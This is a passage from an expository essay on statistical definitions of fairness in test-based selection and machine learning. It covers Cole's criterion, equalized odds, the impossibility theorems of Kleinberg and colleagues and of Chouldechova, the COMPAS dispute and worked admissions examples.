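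An example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns concerns women whose records show that they repay loans less often than men. The records may be misleading because lenders allowed men more delays, or the difference may be real because women are more often single parents. The women are responsible for neither cause, so if it is unfair to disadvantage people for things outside their control, the second case seems to call for correction as much as the first. This leads to a rule that requires equal selection rates if and only if the groups are born with equal potential and either biased measurement has made them look unequal or unjust circumstances in life have made them unequal.

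Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule with two counterexamples. In the first, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near chemical factories, where pollution makes their children more likely to have a severe congenital disorder. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. If doctors can predict the disorder perfectly, they should treat more patients from the poorer group. Equal treatment rates would harm somebody without helping anyone, so injustice does not always call for equal rates.

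In the second case, a rescue service sends drones to a flooded region. A drone saves more people in the dense city, where most of one group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the other group lives. A system that saves as many people as possible could leave the suburban group with a tenth of the other group's chance of rescue. No past injustice put that group in the suburbs, but Hertweck and colleagues still think the service should move toward equal rescue rates, even if it saves somewhat fewer people, because everyone has an equal claim to rescue.

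The first example is more convincing, as they acknowledge, but it is very different from the college case. Nobody without the disorder wants the therapy, and the prediction is perfect. College places are scarce, most applicants want one, and the test makes many mistakes, so any way of distributing the places leaves someone with a complaint. In reply to a similar objection, Hertweck and colleagues argue that admission can also harm people if the university is too demanding for them.

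That reply leads to the main objection to using proportional shares as compensation, which is that a class selected at equal rates includes people whose disadvantages have already affected their preparation. About 41 percent of the minority students in the pool would fail, compared with 22 percent of the majority students, and the last minority applicant admitted would be more likely to fail than to succeed. Cole warned that quotas could overlook the outcome measure and lead to large-scale failure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise treats it as a drawback that the rule requires equal outcomes even when one group's prospects are much better.

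The strength of this objection depends on the numbers and on how much failing harms a student. In the pool, equal selection rates raise the minority's successful students from about 3 to about 12, and its failures from 1 to 8. If failing means a lost year and a large debt, the 8 who fail have a strong complaint, although they might still have preferred to take the chance. If the college helps students catch up, fewer of them will fail. The objection is therefore much stronger against a population benchmark in a demanding course than against Thorndike's rule, under which the whole class has almost as many successes as it would under the regression criterion.

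### Groups as claimants

Some defenders of proportional shares hold that a group that a society has excluded as a group is entitled to a share of its colleges and offices. They treat the question of which members receive the places as secondary. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) traces statistical parity to "collectivist egalitarianism" and names affirmative action by caste in India, and by race and gender in the United States, as its largest application.

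Critics answer that only individuals attend college or lose a place there. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) offers a mathematical version of this objection. Given its definitions of merit, justice and fair procedures, fairness between groups and justice to individuals are compatible only where justice is perfectly realized. The paper concedes that this result could instead be a reason to base group fairness on something other than a theory of justice, as believers in group claims would presumably do.

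Someone who accepts group claims must still decide which groups have them, and that cannot be read off the statistics. Suppose that half of each racial group in the pool are women. The college admits 20 minority men, no minority women, 30 majority men and 50 majority women. Its selection rate is 20 percent for the minority, the majority, men and women, so it satisfies the rule for both race and sex. Yet it rejects all 50 minority women. *Fairness Through Awareness* notes more generally that equal rates across groups do not imply equal rates across their subgroups. The college could add minority women to the groups it counts, but the same thing can then happen to poor minority women, and with enough categories each group contains only a few people.

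The choice of groups also determines which applicants become worse off. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) models admissions from a rich and a poor region. Past injustice has concentrated minority applicants in the poor region, but an applicant's preparation is affected by region, not race. If a college in such a model reserves places by race and fills them by score, minority applicants from the rich region have the best chance of getting them. Majority applicants from the poor region face a higher cutoff than before, although they went to the same schools as the minority applicants whose disadvantage the policy was meant to correct.

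## Criteria that equalize the chances of people who would succeed

Thorndike's rule gives each group places in proportion to the number of its applicants who would succeed, but it does not require that those applicants receive the places. Cole's criterion requires that applicants who would reach the pass mark have the same chance of selection in every group. Cole presented it as a refinement of Thorndike's rule.

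### Cole's criterion

As a formula:

selected minority applicants who would succeed / all minority applicants who would succeed = selected majority applicants who would succeed / all majority applicants who would succeed

If two applicants could both do the work but the college usually rejects the capable members of one applicant's group, that applicant has a worse chance than the other because of her group. Cole thinks this is unfair, so her criterion requires capable applicants in each group to have the same risk of being rejected, though the college does not have to admit everyone who would succeed.

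A common cutoff of .71 in the pool of 500 falls far short of this standard. The college admits about 73 of the 200 majority applicants who would succeed, but only about 3 of the 31 minority applicants who would. Under Thorndike's rule the gap is narrower, and the college admits 34 percent of these majority applicants and 27 percent of these minority applicants.

Cole used trial and error to find the cutoffs that close the gap. She chose a minority cutoff and used tables of the two-variable normal distribution to look up the share of the minority who would both score above it and succeed. The majority's success rate is 1.62 times the minority's, so the corresponding share of the majority had to be 1.62 times as large, which determined the majority's cutoff. She repeated this with different minority cutoffs until the number of places filled came to 100.

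| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | −.02 | .81 |
| Places | 16 | 84 |
| Applicants who would succeed | 31 | 200 |
| Of these, selected | 10 | 65 |
| Their chance of selection | 32% | 32% |

Under this criterion, the college admits about 7 more minority students who will succeed, and about 8 fewer majority students who will, than it does under the common cutoff. The criterion therefore changes which capable students the college admits but does not increase their number.

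One argument for doing so starts from the outcome instead of the score. Among applicants in the pool who would finish exactly at the pass mark, the average score is 0 for the majority and −.75 for the minority. The gap is the same at every level of the outcome, even though equal scores predict equal grades in this pool. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Thorndike mentioned this reverse prediction, from outcome to score, almost as an aside. One of Darlington's four definitions from 1971 is based on it. A National Research Council committee used similar reasoning in 1989 when it proposed adjusting the test scores used to refer people to jobs.

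### Who pays for a poor test

Unlike the regression criterion, Cole's criterion gives more places to a group whose outcomes the test predicts badly. In the earlier example of two equally able groups, ranking by predicted outcome selected 21 percent of the well-predicted group and 5 percent of the other. If the groups are the same size and the number of places stays the same, Cole's criterion selects 12 and 15 percent. When the test predicts badly, more of a group's places go to people who fail, so the college has to offer that group more places to give its capable applicants the same chance.

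In Cole's Case C, the groups also have equal averages, but the minority's regression line is flatter. The regression criterion and the equal-risk rule select very few minority applicants, whereas her criterion selects a larger share of the minority than of the majority. The expected success rate among everyone selected falls from .88 under the equal-risk rule to .81 under hers. In Case D, where the equal-risk rule admits no minority applicants, it falls from .81 to .75.

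Cole considers these losses modest. They look larger when counted as failures, since 19 people in a class of 100 would fail in Case C instead of 12. She thinks many people will put applicants' rights first, especially at public colleges and agencies, unless the investment in each person is prohibitive.

Her criterion also gives the institution a reason to improve its test, because the institution now bears the consequences of poor predictions. It may even use a different test for each group. Suppose the college in the example finds a test that works as well for the poorly predicted group as for the other. It would then take 13 percent of each group, and the people who would succeed would have a 22 percent chance of selection instead of 19. The poorly predicted group would have fewer places but more graduates. This argument requires a better test to be available. If results in one group depend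 heavily on illness or money troubles that nobody can foresee, the college will continue to bear the consequences of errors it cannot correct.

The rule has no built-in preference for minorities. When Cole swapped the two groups' data, the regression criterion sometimes put the majority at a disadvantage, and her criterion gave the majority more places.

### Rediscovery and equalized odds

Four decades later, computer scientists arrived at the same formula. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) required that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. They called the rule "equal opportunity", which is also the name of a much older moral ideal with several competing versions. According to *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues independently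 proposed an equivalent rule at about the same time.

Hardt and colleagues defended the rule for much the same reason as Cole, that it shifts the burden of poor predictions from disadvantaged groups to the decision maker, who can do something about it. They also compared it with a rule requiring equal selection rates. If one group repays its loans more often than another, that rule would prevent even a lender with perfect foresight from lending to exactly the people who would repay. Cole's criterion always permits perfect selection, and it becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve.

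Hardt and colleagues also made the rule practical for complicated models. A lender can train its model without any fairness requirement and then choose a separate cutoff for each group. They proved that if the model's predictions are the best possible given the available information, adjusting the cutoffs afterward works as well as building the requirement in from the start.

Their stronger rule, equalized odds, adds a second condition:

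- people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group
- people who would fail also have the same chance of selection in every group

Hutchinson and Mitchell found that Petersen and Novick had already considered this rule's two conditions together in 1976. Cole's cutoffs in the pool very nearly satisfy both, since they admit about 9 percent of the people in each group who would fail.

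The two rules differ much more when the test works better for one group. For the two equally able groups, the results are as follows, with the well-predicted group first in each pair:

| Rule | Share selected | Chance for those who would succeed | Chance for those who would fail | Success rate of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression criterion | 21% / 5% | 33% / 8% | 9% / 3% | 76% |
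| Cole's criterion | 12% / 15% | 19% / 19% | 4% / 10% | 73% |
| Equalized odds | 13% / 13% | 18% / 18% | 9% / 9% | 66% |

To satisfy equalized odds, the college can select no more accurately in any group than in the one whose success it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this with a partly random cutoff, where the college admits everyone above a high score, rejects everyone below a low score, and tosses a coin for those in between.

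In this example, moving from Cole's criterion to equalized odds slightly reduces the chances of applicants in both groups who would succeed. The only applicants who gain are those in the well-predicted group who would fail. Hardt and colleagues value the pressure that equalized odds puts on an institution to predict well for everyone. That is a good reason to use it if the institution can improve its predictions, but a weak one otherwise.

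### The unknown future and the known score

The college does not know which applicants would succeed, but it can still apply Cole's criterion because it needs only each group's rates, which it can estimate from past applicants. But those estimates have to cover people the college would normally have rejected, and they are unstable in small groups. In the simulations in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, successful people's chances of selection should have been equal in both groups, but the ratio between them ranged from .86 to 1.20.

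A more serious difficulty is that equal chances on average can still mean unequal treatment of individuals. Suppose a minority applicant and a majority applicant both score .5, both have a 61 percent predicted chance of success, and both would succeed. The college admits the minority applicant and rejects the majority applicant, who can use Cole's own reasoning to complain that she lost her place because of her group. At the cutoffs, a minority applicant has about a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 68 percent for a majority applicant.

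A defender can answer that the comparison should begin before anyone takes the test. At that point, a capable minority applicant can expect a lower score than a majority applicant who would do equally well, and the separate cutoffs make up for the difference. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances before the test or their treatment once the scores are known. Richard Sawyer and colleagues, whom Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, described the choice as between "equal treatment for equal prediction" and "equal selection for equal success". Cole tends to describe a conflict between applicants and the institution, which leaves out the majority applicant with a score of .5.

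Even a test that gives equally able people the same chance of passing can violate Cole's criterion. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) illustrate this in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* with two groups in which everyone is able enough to deserve selection. In one group, 80 percent are moderately above the required ability and 20 percent are far above it. In the other group, the proportions are reversed. The test wrongly rejects 16 percent of the moderately able and 2 percent of the highly able, whatever their group. It therefore rejects 13 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, because more of the first group's members are close to the required ability.

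This effect explains a small part of the gap between Cole's cutoffs in the pool. To give people with the same future grades the same chance of selection, the college would set the cutoffs .75 apart and admit about 15 minority applicants. Cole's cutoffs are .83 apart and admit 16, because the minority applicants who would succeed are on average closer to the pass mark. Most of the gap therefore compensates for lower scores among people who would perform equally well. In Borsboom and colleagues' example, separate cutoffs lack that justification and would favor some people over others who are just as able. They add that many people consider separate cutoffs unfair in any case.

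### Applicants who would fail

Under Cole's criterion, a college may admit any number of the people in each group who would fail. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes an extreme hiring case in which an employer satisfies the criterion while selecting 94 unqualified men, and concludes that the criterion does not adequately measure fairness. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the usual defense that wrongly denying people an opportunity is often worse than giving it to people who have not earned it.

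The defense is most convincing where failure hurts the person selected. Someone who would default on a loan and lose her house has little reason to complain that a lender refused her. A job is different because an employee dismissed after a year has still had a year's pay. If an employer gives that benefit to unqualified men much more often than to unqualified women, the women have a reasonable complaint, which equalized odds addresses by requiring equal selection rates among the unqualified as well.

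Both rules also treat the pass mark as a sharp moral boundary. Under Cole's criterion, a student who would fall just short of it has no claim to a place. In the pool, at least, the choice of pass mark has little effect on how the places are divided. Raising it by one standard deviation would reduce the minority's share from 13 places to about 10 under Thorndike's rule and leave it at about 16 under Cole's.

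Cole later became more cautious about relying on any one statistic. In her paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993), she wrote that fairness "cannot be represented by a single number from a single approach". She wanted people to judge fairness from many kinds of evidence, including a test's content and the conditions in which people take it.

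Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit on their own rules by comparing two imaginary situations. In the first, a lender can use a record of financial behavior that differs between groups only because their repayment rates differ. Adding group membership makes the lender's predictions more accurate but looks like profiling, and equalized odds removes it. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is richer. A lender that considers only wealth does not seem to discriminate directly, yet it violates equalized odds and would have to adjust its scores by group to comply.

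They then chose numbers that gave the groups, the repayments, the most accurate scores and the corrected scores the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only these data must therefore give the same result for profiling by group as for lending by wealth. Even a lender who saw the information behind the scores could not tell the two situations apart without also knowing what that information meant or what had caused the differences.

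## Why the criteria select different people

In the pool of 500 applicants, four of the criteria fill the 100 places as follows:

| Criterion | Majority places | Minority places | Distance between cutoffs | Expected successes in the class | Average predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression criterion | 96 | 4 | 0 | 76.3 | 0.65 |
| Constant ratio criterion | 87 | 13 | 0.67 | 75.6 | 0.63 |
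| Cole's criterion | 84 | 16 | 0.83 | 75.0 | 0.62 |
| Equal selection rates | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 74.3 | 0.60 |

Between the first row and the last, the minority's places rise from 4 to 20 and the number of successes in the class falls by two. With equal selection rates, the college still gets about 28 of the 30 successes that ranking by prediction adds over a random draw. The loss is also small for a college that cares about more than whether students pass, since the average outcome falls by only a twentieth of a standard deviation.

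The loss is small because the college exchanges applicants who are close to the cutoff. At the common cutoff, the last person admitted has the same chance of success in either group, so the first exchange barely reduces the number of successes. Each further exchange reduces it more, because the college rejects a stronger majority applicant and admits a weaker minority applicant. The first 9 exchanges take the college from the regression criterion to Thorndike's rule and reduce the number of successes by 0.7. The next 7 take it to equal selection rates and reduce the number by another 1.3.

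These 16 exchanges change the admission decision for 32 people. The choice of rule here therefore mostly affects who gets in and only slightly affects how well the class does, though the difference in successes was larger in Cole's Cases C and D.

### Darlington's four correlations

Darlington showed in 1971 why such rules select different people. He expressed each rule as a required value for the correlation between group membership and test score. That value depends on the correlation between group and outcome and the correlation between score and outcome, which are .2 and .5 in his example.

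| Definition | Required correlation between group and score | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regression criterion | r(group, outcome) / r(score, outcome) | .4 |
| 2. Thorndike's rule | r(group, outcome) | .2 |
| 3. Reverse prediction | r(group, outcome) × r(score, outcome) | .1 |
| 4. No link between group and score | 0 | 0 |

The first definition requires that once the college knows an applicant's score, group membership adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. In correlations, that means

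r(group, outcome) − r(group, score) × r(score, outcome) = 0

and solving for r(group, score) gives the formula in the first row. The third definition swaps the roles of score and outcome. Among people with the same outcome, it requires that group membership say nothing about the score.

The pool is very close to Darlington's example. With both groups combined, the correlation is .196 between group and outcome, .528 between score and outcome, and .371 between group and score. The last figure is exactly what the first definition requires. To satisfy one of the other definitions instead, the college could add points to every minority applicant's score. It would add half a point for the second definition, three quarters of a point for the third, and a full point for the fourth. A common cutoff on the adjusted scores would then admit about 10, 15 or 20 minority applicants, respectively.

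The second definition gives 10 places, while Thorndike's own rule gives 13. Darlington's version compares the groups over the whole range of scores, but Thorndike's depends on how many places there are. If the college had 231 places, one for everyone who would succeed, the half-point adjustment would match Thorndike's rule exactly.

The first three definitions differ less as the test improves. If the correlation between score and outcome were .8 instead of .5, they would require correlations of .25, .2 and .16, and with perfect prediction all three would require .2. If it were only .25, they would require .8, .2 and .05. Below .2, the first definition requires a correlation greater than 1, so no test that weak can meet it. The fourth definition agrees with the other three only when group and outcome are uncorrelated, in which case all four require zero.

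Darlington used these formulas to prove that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do equally well. The second definition is always the geometric mean of the first and third, but he warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody". According to Cole, Darlington rejected all four definitions in favor of an openly chosen bonus for one group.

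Correlations are only a rough guide to selection. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the first, third and fourth definitions match modern criteria exactly only if all the variables are normally distributed, which is impossible for group membership because it has only two values. The later theorems avoid this problem by counting people instead of using correlations.

### Success rates and error rates

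Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked predictive parity to errors with a formula that holds for any group and any selection rule. In the terms of college admissions, it is

chance for those who would fail = [success rate / (1 − success rate)] × [(1 − v) / v] × chance for those who would succeed

Here "chance" means the chance of selection, and v is the share of selected people who succeed. Predictive parity requires v to be equal across groups.

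The formula follows from counting. Under Cole's criterion, the college selects 65 of the 200 majority applicants who would succeed. These 65 make up 78 percent of the majority students it admits. The other 22 percent, about 19 people, would fail. There are 200 majority applicants who would fail, so their chance of selection is about 9 percent.

The minority's chances at these cutoffs are nearly the same as the majority's, but only 61 percent of admitted minority students would succeed, compared with 78 percent of admitted majority students. This is because the first factor in the formula, success rate / (1 − success rate), is 1 for the majority and only .45 for the minority, so if both chances are the same for the two groups, v must differ.

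Suppose the college instead required that 75 percent of those admitted from each group succeed, and somehow kept the chance of selection at 32 percent for everyone who would succeed. People who would fail would then have an 11 percent chance of selection in the majority and 5 percent in the minority. The college can in principle make any two of the three quantities equal across the groups, but the third must then differ, unless the groups have the same success rate or nobody selected fails.

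The best-known case of this conflict is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, which is predictive parity. Chouldechova confirmed both findings in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that they were connected. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If a program had predictive parity and detected the same share of reoffenders in each group, those rates alone would make black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6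 times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

A critic might suspect that the conflict comes from dividing people into the selected and the rejected, and that a system reporting only probabilities would avoid it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved otherwise. They considered scores that state each person's probability of success and set three conditions:

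- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a probability of 70 percent, 70 percent succeed, and likewise for every other probability.
- Balance among those who would succeed: their average score is the same in every group.
- Balance among those who would fail: their average score is also the same in every group.

They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal success rates or prediction is perfect.

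The proof needs little more than addition. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of its members who would succeed. Let p be the group's success rate, y the average score of those who would succeed, and x the average score of those who would fail. Then

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone who would fail has a score of 0 and everyone who would succeed has a score of 1. If p is the same in both groups, the college can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone a score of p, but such scores are useless for choosing among applicants.

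The predicted chances of success in the pool are calibrated, but applicants who would succeed have an average predicted chance of 58 percent in the majority and 41 percent in the minority. For those who would fail, the averages are 42 and 26 percent. Minority applicants who would succeed therefore have a slightly lower predicted chance, on average, than majority applicants who would fail.

The theorem applies to any method of assigning probabilities, including human judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the closer the three conditions come to holding, the closer the data must be to one of the two exceptions.

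A group's average calibrated score is its success rate, so calibration conflicts with equal average scores when groups' success rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarizes later results, including proofs that equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration each conflict with the other two, and that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, by Defrance and De Bie, identifies the largest sets of common criteria that a selection rule can satisfy together.

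These results show that an institution cannot satisfy all the criteria at once, but they do not determine which it should give up. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The proofs also do not establish that fairness requires each condition. Someone who thinks only calibration matters can accept the theorem and conclude that ProPublica measured the wrong thing, while someone who thinks error rates matter most can accept it and conclude that Northpointe did.

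### Equal measurement and unequal errors

These conflicts can arise even when a test measures all groups equally fairly. The example from Borsboom and colleagues showed that error rates can differ between groups even under what they call measurement invariance, where equally able people have the same distribution of test scores whatever their group. This applies to other errors as well as the rejection of capable people.

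Suppose that half of one group has the ability a job requires. The second group has the same spread of ability but averages one standard deviation lower, so only 16 percent of its members have enough. Within the first group, test scores correlate with ability at .8, and everyone faces the same cutoff, set at the score a person with exactly the required ability would get on average. The results are:

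| | Higher-ability group | Lower-ability group |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people whom the test accepts | 80% | 72% |
| Accepted people who are capable | 80% | 54% |
| Incapable people whom the test rejects | 80% | 88% |
| Rejected people who are incapable | 80% | 94% |

Borsboom and colleagues explain the pattern as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each part of a population changes when the parts are combined. In their illustration, 50 women and 50 men look for work. The police hire 80 percent of applicants of either sex, and the fire department hires 30 percent. If 40 of the women and 10 of the men apply to the police, and the rest apply to the fire department, 35 women and 20 men find jobs, although neither department favors women. In testing, levels of ability correspond to the departments, and the lower group's capable members are more often close to the cutoff.

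The original proof assumed normally distributed ability and a linear relationship between ability and score. In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected an inequality that was reversed for groups with different spreads of ability. They then extended the result to many other distributions and to any test that is more likely to accept people of higher ability.

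The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues start by holding some of a test's accuracy rates equal across groups, and show that others must then differ. Borsboom and colleagues instead start by requiring equal treatment at each level of ability, and under their assumptions all four rates in the table differ between groups.

Roger Millsap published a related result in 1997 that is more awkward for the regression criterion. When two groups differ in ability, a test that measures equally well in both will almost never have the same regression line in both. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a test maker could therefore sometimes make a test pass Cleary's check by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. They conclude that equal measurement is the better definition of an unbiased test, since a test can meet Cleary's definition even if equally able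 people can expect different scores because of their ethnicity.

That is a good argument about what a test should measure, but it does not establish how a college should use one. A college that wants students who will earn high grades can reply that it needs accurate predictions and can observe ability only through imperfect scores. Borsboom and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can define fair test use unambiguously.

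### Ways around the theorems

One proposed way around these conflicts is to apply one criterion to the scores and another to the decisions. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed when an institution can keep its scores calibrated and still make decisions with equal error rates. Cole's cutoffs come close to doing this in the pool, but predictive parity fails and the main objection to separate cutoffs still applies.

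Another approach is to accept small differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that few practitioners need exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable in some settings. In experiments on five real data sets, they found many models that came close to both predictive parity and equal error rates, even when groups' success rates differed moderately. Having fewer places to fill could make such models easier to find.

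The pool is a harder case because the groups' success rates are 19 points apart. No pair of cutoffs that fills the 100 places brings all three differences below 10 points. The closest pair admits about 11 minority applicants, but the groups still differ by between 11 and 12 points both in the success rate of those selected and in the chance that someone who would succeed is selected.

Tolerances in percentage points can also hide large differences when places are scarce. At the common cutoff, applicants who would fail have an 11 percent chance of selection if they are in the majority and a 2 percent chance if they are in the minority. That difference is within a 10-point tolerance, although the majority's chance is about seven times the minority's. The work of Bell and colleagues gives good reason not to treat the theorems as a practical barrier everywhere, but someone still has to choose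 the tolerance and decide whether to measure it in points or as a ratio.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure the size of the conflict instead of asking only whether it exists. For scores that are calibrated in the population as a whole, they prove that

calibration gaps + balance gaps = mean squared error × difference in group makeup

The left side is a weighted total of the ways scores can violate the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues. Mean squared error is a standard measure of how far predictions are from outcomes. The last term is a group's share of the people who would succeed minus its share of those who would fail. For the majority in the pool, these shares are 87 percent and 74 percent.

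Because the pool's scores are calibrated within each group, the total consists entirely of balance gaps, about 17 points among those who would succeed and 16 among those who would fail. If better information halved the mean squared error, the weighted total would halve too. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of gap for another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. In experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one gap tended to increase another and also raised the total. This is a strong argument for improving the test before adjusting its results. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a low total does not prove that either group has been treated fairly.

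Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict can disappear when outcomes are measured on a scale instead of as pass or fail. In their example, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the predictor is based only on whether each person will finish in the upper or lower half, so it predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half, but within each half the groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The predictions are calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome have the same prediction, even though one group does much better on average.

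This exception does not apply to the pool, because the majority's share rises steadily with the outcome and predictions vary less than outcomes do. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the criteria conflict under those conditions.

A different response is to change the criteria. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that equalized odds and predictive parity can be modified so that they no longer conflict. The modification uses matching, a method from causal research that compares members of different groups who are alike in other respects. But a college would have to decide which respects count. If it matched applicants on school quality, for example, the comparison would leave out any gap in success caused by bad schools. Critics who think colleges should compensate for bad schools would object to this omission.

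Finally, the theorems assume each group's success rate is fixed, but people may change their behavior in response to how an institution treats them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model institutions that can also set the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit. The institution first equalizes error rates, partly by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both groups behave in the desired way equally often. Success rates are then equal, so predictive parity and equal error rates no longer conflict.

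The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for members of different groups. A tax agency might have to fine people in one group more than people in another for the same violation. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income, which some people already accept, and show that the consequences can remain equal in many circumstances. Where they cannot, the institution has to choose between equal consequences and the combination of equal error rates and predictive parity.

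## The argument that statistics cannot choose among them

The theorems show that an institution must give up some of the criteria. In the 1970s several of the people who had proposed or compared criteria concluded that no further calculation could tell it which ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. The criteria conflict. In most real cases, they require a college with the same applicants and the same test to admit different people.
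2. Data and mathematics show what each criterion would bring about, including who gets in, how many of them succeed, and whose capable applicants the college turns away.
3. To prefer one of these results to another is to make a judgment of value.
4. Data and mathematics do not supply that judgment.

It follows that data and mathematics are not enough to choose a criterion.

The parts of the argument come from different people. Darlington proved a version of the first premise in 1971, and Cole wrote soon afterward that each definition of bias rests on different values. Thorndike remarked in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved in one's judgment" of what counts as fair use of a test, and Novick and Petersen later quoted him. Linn wrote in *In Search of Fair Selection Procedures* (1976) that "Values are implicit in the models" and that people need to deal with them explicitly. Hutchinson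 and Mitchell collected these remarks in their history of the period.

The remarks make different points. Thorndike's is about the person who judges whether a use of a test is fair. Linn's is about the formulas, since a college that adopts one takes on its values even if nobody there has thought about them. Darlington was more interested in who should decide. He wanted to replace "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", which would make the balance between accurate prediction and cultural considerations an open question of policy. Hunter and Schmidt, also in 1976, connected the criteria with ethical theories.

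Facts can still settle a choice once people agree on a value. Suppose the college has reserved 20 places for the minority in the pool of 500 and must fill them by score or by lottery. About 12 of the 20 students would succeed if chosen by score, and about 6 if chosen by lottery, so anyone who wants students to succeed will prefer scores. Choosing between the regression criterion and equal selection rates is harder. Switching from the regression criterion to equal selection rates raises the number of successful minority students from 3 to 12 but lowers the number of successful majority students from 73 to 62. Agreeing that more successes are better does not settle how to weigh one group's gain against the other's loss.

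The argument also does not prove that every criterion is as good as any other. Su (1976), in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, comes closer to that view. Su reasons that people who agree with the importance an institution gives to each result will call its procedure fair and others will call it unfair, so a universal procedure for fair selection can never exist. That is true if a fair procedure must be accepted by everyone. But people can disagree about a question that has an answer, and moral argument might favor one criterion over another.

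Statistics could have offered a practical reason to choose among the criteria if one had been much harder to measure than the others. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* used simulations to compare Thorndike's rule, Cole's criterion and predictive parity, and found that chance affected all three about equally. It found "no compelling statistical reason" to prefer any of them and concluded that the choice should depend on the testing agency's goals. Thorndike's rule is meant to protect applicants, Cole's criterion to protect people who would succeed, and predictive parity to protect people who have already been hired. Because both simulated groups came from one population, the study did not examine cases in which the rules conflict, but it does remove one practical reason for choosing among them.

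### Values that the criteria share

Comparing the criteria reveals the values on which they differ, but not the choices that most of them share, such as what counts as success. When Thorndike complained in 1971 that discussions of fairness assumed "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" of success, he was pointing to three separate problems. A statistician can study reliability by measuring the same students twice. To find out whether grades are biased, she needs a better measure of performance to compare them with, and that measure may be biased too. Relevance depends on what the institution is trying to achieve, which a statistician cannot determine from the grades.

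The choice of outcome measure can matter as much as the choice of criterion. Suppose the 500 people in the pool are applying for jobs. In the employment research that Camilli cites, the typical gap in job performance was about a third of a standard deviation, and about a tenth on objective tests. The table gives the minority's share of the 100 places for these two gaps and the original one. In all three cases, the test scores are the same and the correlation between score and outcome is .5 within each group.

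| Gap in average outcomes | Regression criterion | Constant ratio criterion | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original pool) | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 19 | 20 |

An employer that always follows the regression criterion would hire from 4 to 16 minority applicants, depending on how it measures good work. In the original pool, the number would change that much only if the employer switched from the regression criterion to Cole's. An objective test may be less open to prejudice than a supervisor's rating, but a supervisor may notice whether someone helps colleagues or turns up on time. An employer choosing between the two measures is deciding what it wants from its workers.

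The outcome measure has less influence within each group, because the employer still hires the highest scorers. Camilli notes that when a test predicts only modestly, its content and errors affect who gets in more than the definition of success does. If job success depends on motivation and the test measures only reasoning, a motivated applicant with an average score will lose out under every row of the table.

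A regression also cannot show whether the test or the outcome measure is at fault when the two disagree. Suppose instructors grade minority students a quarter of a standard deviation too low. A test that correctly predicted the quality of those students' work would then appear to overpredict their performance by the same amount. To explain the finding that the SAT overpredicts black students' college grades, Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than the grades.

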